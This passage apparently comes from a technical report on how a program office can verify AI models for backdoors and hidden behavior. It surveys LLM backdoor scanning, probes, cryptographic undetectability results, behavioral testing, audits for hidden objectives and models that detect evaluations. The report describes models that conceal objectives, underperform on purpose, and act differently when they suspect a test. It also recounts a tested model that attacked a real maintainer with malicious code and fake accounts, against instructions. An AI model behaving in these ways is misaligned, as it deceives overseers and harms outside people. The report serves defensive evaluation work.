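In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) considered the case of an auditor who has the model's weights and knows what behavior to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model. They built about 800 backdoored models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, and others made it write in a hostile tone or disparage a particular person.

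In these tests, methods that adjust a string of tokens step by step until the model misbehaves never found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

A simple look-up did better. The researchers added about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 prompts, one at a time, and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had included the real trigger among the tokens, so the result shows only that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. Testing each model took about 3.6 million prompts, and testing every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion.

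Some models were so easy to jailbreak that the planted trigger was hard to tell apart from other inputs. In one test, 97% of random candidate triggers made the model label dangerous requests as safe. Hughes and colleagues removed most such false positives by measuring how the input affects the link between a model's weights and its refusals. Planted triggers weakened this link more than jailbreaks did.

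Triggers with a meaning were sometimes easier to find because related ideas also set off the backdoor. A backdoor trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. An office could therefore test a list of ports, military units and vehicle types without guessing the attacker's exact trigger.

Hughes and colleagues also tried to hide backdoors by training models to behave internally like the original model on clean examples. Backdoors that produced a hostile tone often still worked after this training, with an average attack success rate of about 68% in models with one to seven billion weights. Backdoors that turned off refusals mostly failed, and the training ruined the models with eight billion weights. Hiding a backdoor this way can therefore weaken it or damage the model, and how much depends on what the attacker wants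 the backdoor to do.

### Noticing that a backdoor is firing

Finding a trigger before acceptance is a different task from detecting, during use, that a prompt has activated a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this distinction when it discusses probes, which are simple formulas that classify a model's activations. To build one, a researcher records activations for prompts that activate the backdoor and prompts that do not, then subtracts one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. The probe measures how far each new prompt's activations lie in that direction and raises an alarm if the value exceeds a chosen threshold.

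The Software Engineering Institute tested probes on 40 language models trained for TrojAI. The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The signal was usually strong by the fourth of the models' 32 layers, well before they produced an answer. The average was a nearly perfect 0.998 for backdoors whose reply directly followed the trigger in training, but 0.865 when the reply could appear anywhere later in the text. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for each backdoor after seeing the results.

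More importantly, the researchers trained these probes on prompts containing the trigger, which a program office would not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites other experiments in which probes trained on generic pairs of contrasting text, without the trigger, scored above 99% on models built to behave harmfully when triggered. It warns that a different family of models, or a backdoor trained to evade a known probe, may not leave the same signal. A monitor that looks for harmful requests may also fail. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger makes a harmful request look harmless inside the model.

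A probe can't clear a model for acceptance, because it has nothing to detect until somebody sends a prompt containing the trigger. It is more useful as an alarm after deployment, if the office can run the model on its own computers. But if analysts send 10,000 prompts a day and the probe wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to review 100 false alarms a day.

Sparse autoencoders might eventually help auditors learn more about what a backdoor responds to. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one idea, such as "quantity" or "music". The Software Engineering Institute trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on each layer of two question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". Many features were easy to interpret,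 but none clearly corresponded to the backdoor. The backdoored model's features changed when the trigger appeared, but harmless text changed them in much the same way.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with models of one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the behavior, so switching one off might leave the backdoor working. Suppressing features in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, could stop the language switch. The researchers knew the triggers and used them to find the relevant features.

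Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful action and tried to recover a trigger based on meaning. They searched for a change to the model's activations that would produce the action, then compared that change with an autoencoder's features to see what idea it resembled. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes further training that gets a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

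### Testing the scanners on realistic backdoors

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves, usually with a short, fixed trigger. Microsoft's team built 45 of its 47 backdoored models, and the other two were public demonstrations with the same trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that the backdoors they built may be easier to find than those found in practice. Hughes and colleagues think triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation are more dangerous than most of those they tested. The office therefore cannot use any published detection rate to estimate how likely it is to catch a competent adversary.

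The office can get a more relevant estimate of detection probability by poisoning copies of the contractor's base model. For the report-writing model, the triggers could include a port, a military unit or a date, and the poisoned replies could leave out or play down certain vehicles. Some copies should have only 50 or 100 poisoned examples in their training data. If the scanners caught 12 of 20 such models, the measured detection probability would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. The office should also fine-tune clean copies on similar reports to measure false alarms.

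The scans need to cover the exact files the office will use. A contractor may deliver an adapter separately from the base model, and a scan of the base model alone would miss a backdoor in the adapter. The office should also run an ordinary malware scan before it loads anything. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that a model file can contain malicious code that runs as soon as someone opens the file, which is a separate problem from a backdoor in the weights.

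## What theory says about verifying a finished model

Every scanner described so far misses some backdoors. A better scanner might catch more, but no practical scanner can catch them all if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank will not find this backdoor by measuring the model's accuracy on its own test data.

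"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in any model so that testers who can only query the model cannot detect it in a practical amount of time. For certain simple networks, the developer can plant a backdoor that remains undetectable even if the tester has the weights and the training data.

To state this precisely, let a tester be any program that examines a model and may raise an alarm. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester satisfies this condition:

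|P(alarm, backdoored model) − P(alarm, honestly trained model)| ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a security setting comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. The tester's detection probability is therefore almost equal to its false alarm rate. A scanner that flags 5% of sound models would also flag about 5% of these backdoored ones, so its alarms would not help identify them.

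| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier feature networks | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Weights and training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | A problem called sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on such functions, and breaking one cipher would not show that none exist. The other two assumptions are more specific. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a many-dimensional grid, and sparse PCA involves finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables. A fast solution to either problem would remove the support for the result that assumes the problem is hard.

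With the query-access backdoor, seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones. A tester who has the weights may notice the extra machinery in the network, but still can't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The developer can also build the network so that further training by the usual method leaves it unchanged, which means the office can't rely on retraining to remove the backdoor.

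In the two weight-access results, the developer runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Auditing the code and every training image would not reveal this. However, these backdoors are easier to copy. In the Fourier feature version, anyone who has seen one triggered input can activate the backdoor on others.

### What a program office should conclude

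The theorems rule out any guarantee that a scanner will find every backdoor, so the office should not believe a vendor that claims its scanner can. Scanners can still catch careless or ordinary backdoors, and the best TrojAI scanners caught many of them.

The attacker in these theorems also controls how the model is trained. In the vehicle example, the prime contractor and the supplier of the pretrained model both have that control. A dishonest labeler can only poison the training data by altering images and labels. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical defenses can find its traces.

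*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on attackers who plant a secret rule for recognizing triggers using only the labels of poisoned examples. For the attack to work, the training process must learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labeled examples from the same source could run the same process and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

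Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights fit this argument. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

This would help the office most after an incident, when it might have examples of triggered inputs. Before acceptance, the office usually has none, and Kaneko does not show how to detect a backdoor without them. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned images to the secret rule.

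The theorems are another reason for the office to demand the model's weights. If the office can only query a model, it can't rule out an undetectable backdoor, whatever kind of model it is. The 2022 results showing that backdoors can be undetectable even to testers with the weights cover only two simple kinds of network.

The office can also make it harder to tamper with the random numbers by choosing the generator's starting number after the contractor hands over hashes of its code and data. It would then have to repeat the training, or have a third party do so, to confirm that the contractor used that number. A cryptographic proof of correct computation could replace the repeat run, but producing one takes the contractor considerably more work than the training itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also warn that this remedy suits a contractor that supplies only computing power. It is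 much harder to apply when the office is paying the contractor to decide how to train the model.

### Extensions to modern networks

The two simple networks have little in common with a modern vehicle classifier. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that both have a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. A classifier with many trained layers has no such simple baseline, and an attacker must also account for how each layer affects the next.

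Researchers are now working on more realistic models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks with many layers and a stronger form of undetectability that does not depend on limits to the tester's computing power. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to pretrained image classifiers, which are closer to what a contractor would deliver.

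Earlier work on backdoors covered a broad class of neural networks, including language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program to hide how it works. This method is still far too inefficient for practical use. Another group built backdoors into language models that no efficient tester can activate, even with access to the weights. These backdoors may still be detectable, because a tester might notice that the weights are unusual.

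*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tested the query-access attack on image classification. The attack worked, but the model needed a lot of computation to check for the secret signal. A model that runs much more slowly than its size suggests is therefore worth inspecting more closely.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a buyer might remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them, and credit the analogy to Or Zamir.

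This work builds on an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, such as 47, and asks the program for 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. The correct answers are 67 and 83, and the program then adds those to get 50. The user never asks for 20 + 30, so an error planted on that question does not affect the result. Each attempt uses the program three times and goes wrong at most about 39% of the time if the errors are independent, so a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right.

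A similar method works if the correct answers follow a nearly linear formula. The defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. Each of the two inputs looks like an ordinary random one, so the model's output for it is probably correct.

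Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that such methods work for answers close to linear or polynomial formulas and some other simple functions, including shallow decision trees. A method succeeds if its output is practically the same as one from a clean model chosen without reference to the delivered one. The defender needs only query access and need not assume the contractor is honest. The delivered model must be accurate on average, which the office can check with its sealed test set.

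The main requirements are that the correct answers follow one of these simple patterns and that the defender knows how the inputs are distributed. Nobody has shown that vehicle images meet either requirement. The delivered model can also need to be extremely accurate. For a linear formula with 1,000 input variables, for example, the basic method needs a model whose errors are usually 20,000 times smaller than the error the user will accept. The results are promising, but the office can't yet use them to clean its vehicle classifier.

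Randomized smoothing is easier to apply to images. It adds random noise to several copies of an image and averages the model's outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in the 2022 paper that a version of this can neutralize backdoors whose triggers make only small changes to the input, if the correct answers change smoothly with the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise the office adds can use a larger trigger, such as a pattern painted across a vehicle's roof, which may survive any amount of noise that leaves the vehicle recognizable.

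### A game between attacker and defender

The office could also check each image as it arrives, instead of trying to clear the whole model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this approach as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model that gives one of two answers.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
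3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and must decide which it is.

The defender can see the model's weights and draw more inputs from the same distribution. If computing time is unlimited, the result depends on the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. The best defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to d × ε, up to the 50% it would get by guessing. This defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

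The defender wins by training new models on random inputs labeled by the suspect model. These inputs rarely include one that triggers the backdoor, so the new models learn the suspect model's ordinary behavior. If most of the new models disagree with the suspect model about the input being checked, the defender rejects that input.

Suppose the backdoor changes one answer in a million and d is 1,000. The proof uses about 200,000 inputs for each new model, and the defender loses about 1.5% of the time. If d is 100,000, the same calculation gives no guarantee that the defender will do better than guessing. A rare trigger makes a backdoor harder to find by sampling, but it helps this defender because the new models are less likely to learn the backdoor.

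The general strategy can take an impractical amount of time, but Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defense exists whenever the class of models can be learned quickly and reliably. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defender can do even better by counting the branches the input passes through, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of an unusually long path.

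If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a program made of logic gates so well that no efficient defender can detect it noticeably better than by guessing. Neural networks can imitate such programs, so under the same assumptions no efficient defense works for every network. A defender with the secret key used to build the original program could easily detect the backdoor, which suggests that detailed records of how a contractor built its model could be valuable.

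The most important condition for the office is that the trigger is random. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. An adversary that paints a pattern on a launcher chooses its own trigger, so the guarantee does not cover the vehicle example. The office could still train a few new models on ordinary images labeled by the delivered classifier and send an analyst any image on which the new models disagree with the classifier. Some of those images would just be hard to classify, and the office would have to measure how often that is the case.

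### Proving that a model is close to the best

A sealed test can establish that the vehicle classifier is 95% accurate, but not whether a better contractor could have reached 98% with the same kind of model. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies how a buyer with little data could find this out by questioning a seller it doesn't trust.

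The buyer wants a model h from the seller that satisfies:

error(h) ≤ error of the best model in the class + ε

The error is the average share of wrong answers on ordinary inputs, and ε is the shortfall the buyer will tolerate. Under a valid protocol, an honest seller can convince the buyer to accept a good model, and no dishonest seller can get the buyer to accept one that fails the condition. Each guarantee holds with high probability.

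If the buyer already knows that the best model makes almost no errors, an ordinary test set is enough. Otherwise, the seller has to prove that no model in the class could do much better. Suppose each model in the class labels a vehicle military if it is longer than some cutoff. The seller states that 10% of the images show military vehicles shorter than six meters and another 10% show civilian vehicles longer than eight meters. A cutoff below six meters gets all the long civilian vehicles wrong, and a higher one gets all the short military vehicles wrong, so every cutoff has an error rate of at least 10%. The buyer can check both percentages on a modest random sample. If they are right, a model with an 11% error rate is within one percentage point of the best.

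For a more complex class made of many such cutoffs, learning a good model takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, the VC dimension, while checking one takes a number proportional to √d. If d is 10,000, checking takes about 100 times fewer examples, ignoring constants. In another protocol, the buyer chooses questions for the seller to answer and includes some whose answers it already knows, to catch a seller who lies. But Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues also found a class for which checking takes about as many examples as learning.

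Later work limits the savings. According to *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026), the buyer needs at least about √d/ε² examples for any class. If d is one million and the tolerance is one percentage point, that is about ten million labeled images, ignoring constants, while the office has 5,000. Researchers have extended the idea to other statistical algorithms and to strategies in games. Recent papers such as *Refereed Learning* (2025) and *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) cite the original work, but the office still has no ready-made protocol for a modern image classifier.

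Even a perfect protocol of this kind would not rule out a backdoor, because it certifies only average error. A backdoor whose trigger almost never appears in ordinary images barely changes that average, just as it barely changes the sealed test score, so a contractor could give a valid proof that a backdoored model meets the standard.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses the narrower question of how to trust a model's answer to a single input. A proof for each answer would protect against a backdoor, since a wrong answer would fail the check even if the trigger were present. But such a proof requires a precise rule for what counts as correct, and nobody has a rule that lets a computer verify which vehicle a photograph shows.

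## Testing behavior before acceptance

Since nobody can prove that a modern vehicle classifier has no backdoor, the office should also run it on inputs chosen to make it fail. These behavioral tests need only query access and can expose weaknesses that don't show up in an average score.

### A test plan for the vehicle classifier

The office should write the plan, including the limits, before the model arrives. The limits below are examples, and an office would set its own according to the mission.

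| Test | Inputs | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mission conditions | 1,000 sealed images in each of five conditions | At least 90% correct in every condition |
| Known hard cases | 200 images of vehicles that analysts often confuse | At least 80% correct |
| Degraded images | Sealed images with added blur, haze or compression | At most ten points lost at the worst level expected in service |
| Harmless changes | Eight altered copies of each sealed image | A different answer on at most 2% of the copies |
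| Combined conditions | 30 combinations of ten factors, 20 images each | No combination with six or more errors |
| Second model | 100,000 unlabeled images | None; analysts review disagreements |

Separate minimums prevent a high average from hiding a weakness in snow, but each one also gives a sound model another chance to fail. If a sound model had a 5% chance of missing each of five minimums, it would fail the plan about 23% of the time. The office can reduce this risk by setting the minimums slightly below the accuracy it expects. With a 90% minimum and 1,000 independent images, a model that is truly 92% accurate in snow would fail only about 1% of the time, and one that is truly 88% accurate would pass about 3% of the time.

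Accuracy can also mislead when the vehicle that matters is rare. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense gives the extreme example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which is 99.99999% accurate but useless. The department recommends two other measures: recall, the share of real launchers that the model finds, and precision, the share of its "launcher" answers that are right.

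Suppose two models are each tested on 60 launchers. The first flags 72 objects as launchers, 54 of them correctly, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%. The second flags 50, 45 of them correctly, so its recall is 75% and its precision is 90%. Both have an F1 score, a common combined measure, of 0.82, although the first misses six launchers and the second misses 15. The office should therefore set separate minimums for recall and precision.

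The hard cases should include flatbed trucks that resemble missile transporters, launchers under camouflage nets, and vehicles in unusual places. A tractor on a military base, for example, tests whether the model has learned to recognize tractors or the barns that usually appear beside them.

The office should test degraded images at increasing levels of severity. If accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, 90% and then 62% as haze thickens, analysts need to know at what level of haze the sharp drop begins. The Department of Defense warns that small changes in input can cause large changes in a model's output, and that extreme errors are more common than a bell curve would predict. Developers can train a model to do better in its worst cases, but this usually lowers its average score, so the office should tell bidders which matters more.

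### Changes that should not matter

Metamorphic testing checks whether a model's answers stay consistent when the input changes in a way that shouldn't affect them. If x is an image and T is a harmless change, such as a slight increase in brightness, the rule is:

answer(T(x)) = answer(x)

If the classifier calls a vehicle a launcher, then calls it a flatbed truck after the image is rotated 90 degrees, at least one answer is wrong. The office can tell this without knowing what the vehicle is, so it can run the test on any number of unlabeled images.

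Deciding which changes are harmless takes care. Rotating an overhead image moves the shadows, even though the image has no natural top. If every training image came from the same latitude at about the same hour, shadows on the other side of a vehicle might make the task harder for the model. Heavy compression may remove the detail that distinguishes two vehicles. Analysts should check a sample of the altered images to confirm that they would still give the same answers.

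A model can pass every metamorphic test and still be wrong, for example by calling everything a bus. A backdoored model would also pass if no image contained the trigger. The office can partly address this by testing changes that an attacker might use. It could paste 1,000 markings onto the roofs in 50 launcher images, which takes 50,000 runs. If one marking made the model label 40 of the 50 launchers "civilian trucks", the office would have good reason to reject the model, whatever caused the weakness. However, random markings may never resemble the attacker's, and trigger inversion is a more efficient search if the office has the weights.

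The same method works for the report-writing language model. The office could give it the same list of detected vehicles 300 times, changing only the name of the port, and count the launchers mentioned in each report. Repeating each request several times would show how much the count varies by chance. If reports about one port consistently left out launchers, the office would have found a trigger based on meaning, which automated scanners often miss. The office would have to guess that the trigger might be a port, but it wouldn't have to guess which one.

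### Asking a second model

In differential testing, the office runs two models on the same inputs and studies the cases where they disagree. The second could be a reference model that the office trains on government images with independent labels. Neither model has to be perfect, and the inputs don't need labels.

Two models that are each 95% accurate, with unrelated errors, disagree on at least 9,500 of every 100,000 images, too many for most offices to review. In practice, there would be fewer disagreements because both models tend to fail on the same blurry images. The office can shorten the list further by reviewing only vehicles that the delivered model labels civilian and the reference model labels military.

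Suppose ten of the 100,000 images show launchers with the attacker's roof pattern, and the delivered model classifies all ten as civilian trucks. A reference model that recognizes 95% of launchers would probably identify nine or ten of them correctly, so those images would go on the list. An analyst might then notice their shared pattern, even though nobody knew to look for it.

Comparing the contractor's model with a reference model fails if both learned from the same source. A reference model trained on the contractor's 200,000 images would learn from the 100 poisoned ones too. Both models would then classify the ten launchers as civilian trucks, and because they agree, none of those images would reach an analyst. The same thing can happen if both models start from the same tainted pretrained model, or if one dishonest labeler worked on both datasets.

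If the office has only the contractor's data, it can again train three reference models, each without one subcontractor's images. If two of them classify a launcher as a civilian truck, as the delivered model does, and the third classifies it correctly, the backdoor probably came from the subcontractor whose images the third model was trained without. This doesn't help if the backdoor came from a pretrained model that all three share.

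A losing bidder's classifier could be a cheaper reference model. Before relying on it, the office should check whether the two bidders used the same labeling company, public dataset or pretrained model. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence when the office knows less about where they came from.

### Combinations of conditions

A model may handle snow and low sun separately but fail when they occur together. Suppose the office lists ten factors, such as season, time of day, camera angle, haze, vehicle color and roof covering, with four levels each. That gives 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations.

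Combinatorial testing covers every combination of a few factors at a time instead of every combination of all ten. Ten factors with four levels each make 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair. At least 16 tests are necessary because a test covers only one of a pair's 16 combinations. Sixteen tests can cover every pair for at most five four-level factors, so ten factors need more, but a few dozen tests are enough.

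Even a sound model gets some images wrong, so one image per combination would not be very informative. The plan uses 20 images for each of 30 combinations, or 600 in all. At an ordinary error rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of the 30 combinations has six or more errors is about 1%. A backdoor that always works would cause errors on all 20 launcher images in a combination that triggers it. Photographing launchers in all these conditions may be impractical, so the office may need simulated images. It must then check that the model responds to them much as it does to real ones.

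A backdoor whose trigger needs three factors can easily go undetected. For example, it might work only on a tarpaulin-covered roof in winter at low sun. Any three factors have 64 combinations of levels, so covering them all takes at least 64 tests, and 30 tests can cover at most 47% of them.

Running more tests won't help if none of them includes the trigger. For example, the four levels for roof covering might be bare metal, canvas, netting and a painted number, while the attacker uses a checkerboard. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly warns that the performance of black-box components in untested scenarios is unknown.

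### Auditing a language model

Testers can't list every relevant condition for a model that reads and writes free text. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied how well people could find a model's hidden objective by investigating it. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

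Three teams had the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke the behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. Four teams are too few to measure precisely how much access helps, especially since the teams also differed in their members. But the result supports requiring weights and training data in the contract.

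In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the experiment many times. They planted 14 behaviors in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

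The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
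| Prefilling with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual chat format. In prefilling, the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply. Both worked much better when a second language model generated a wide range of prompts. Honesty steering changes the model's activations to make it more honest, but it often led models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

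One planted behavior resembled a backdoor with a trigger. The model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. If the report-writing model kept inventing analysts who asked about one port, the office would know which port to test.

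None of the three best tools requires the weights, which seems to contradict the earlier experiment. But "query access" varies, and a vendor's chat interface may not let testers remove the chat format, write the start of a reply or have the model write as the user. The office should therefore ask for all three of these abilities in the contract, even if it can't get the weights.

The results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. For the hardest type, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. A competent attacker would presumably choose a training method that makes the model hard to audit. The agent was also told that each model had a planted behavior, so these figures don't show how often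 it would wrongly flag a model without one.

Models that underperform on purpose may be even harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which query access was not enough to identify them.

### Forecasting rare behavior

Even an honest language model may occasionally do something dangerous, such as leaving a launcher out of a report. If this happens once in 50,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests will probably miss it. When a test of that size finds no failures, the rule of three shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same requests by measuring how close each one comes to producing the failure.

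They call this measure the elicitation probability: the chance that the model's reply to a particular request shows the unwanted behavior. Two requests may both produce good reports when tested once, although one would lead to a missing launcher once in 100 attempts and the other once in a million. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, for each test request.
2. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
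3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that matters in a large deployment.

Suppose the office tests 1,000 requests. The fitted line gives an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 at the top 1% of requests and one in 1,000 at the top 0.1%. These are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter. The method assumes that it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold, to −2.25 for 10,000 requests and about −1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would therefore produce the failure about 2% of the time.

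Many small risks can also add up. The chance of at least one failure in n requests is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 requests each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing the failure, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, they came that close 72% of the time and forecast too low 34% of the time. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. An office could use it to decide whether a model needs more testing, but a factor of ten is a wide margin of error for an acceptance limit.

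The method assumes test requests come from the same distribution as requests in use. A program office buying a new system may have no record of real requests, and users will change what they ask as they learn what the model can do. Because the line depends on only ten requests, an unusual test sample can change the forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test.

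If a failure occurs once in 10,000 replies, the office needs tens of thousands of replies to the same request to measure its rate well. Jones and colleagues usually avoided collecting so many replies by calculating the probability of one specific reply from the model's token probabilities, which some vendors don't provide.

A backdoor breaks the method's main assumption, that risk increases smoothly toward the worst requests. The probability of eliciting the backdoored behavior may be close to zero for every ordinary request and 99% for one with the trigger. If the test contains no trigger, evaluators cannot predict that jump from the ten highest scores. The forecast is useful for accidental failures and for triggers that related requests partly activate.

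### Products that detect a test

All these tests assume that the product behaves the same way in the test as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests. During a laboratory test, a car's wheels turn on rollers while its steering wheel stays still, and the car follows a published schedule of speeds. The software recognized these conditions from signals such as steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure.

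Some Volkswagen cars had software that recognized laboratory tests and ran the full emissions controls during them. On the road, the software reduced the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory tests had measured emissions correctly, but only under conditions that the cars could recognize. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

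A vehicle classifier that processes one image at a time gets little information about its surroundings, but the contractor's code that feeds it images may have access to much more. During a test, thousands of images might arrive in a few minutes from one folder, without the location data that a drone normally attaches. The code could use any of these clues, or the computer's date, to switch to a different set of weights. The office should review this code, which is much easier to read than weights. It should also make the test resemble normal operation by copying the field system's file names, location data and image rate, and repeat some tests with the clock set to later dates.

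### Language models that suspect a test

A language model can recognize a test even if no one programmed it to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' ROC-AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance. In each family of commercial models, the newest did best.

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a model at 0.89 could identify about half of real conversations while mistaking only 5% of tests for real ones. If it misbehaved only when it thought a conversation was real, it would misbehave in about half of real conversations but only 5% of tests. The benchmark measures only whether models can distinguish tests from real conversations, not whether they act differently in them.

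The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found evidence that a model's suspicion that it is being tested complicates the results. In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated hacking exercise with internet access. The model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 test runs.

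In AISI's October report on the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model had wrongly described the real maintainer as simulated. They replayed the incident without internet access and edited the model's notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone. Yet even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Before accepting a model, an office therefore has to give it the task and watch what it does, rather than rely on good answers about what it would do.

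The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and read their written reasoning.

| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
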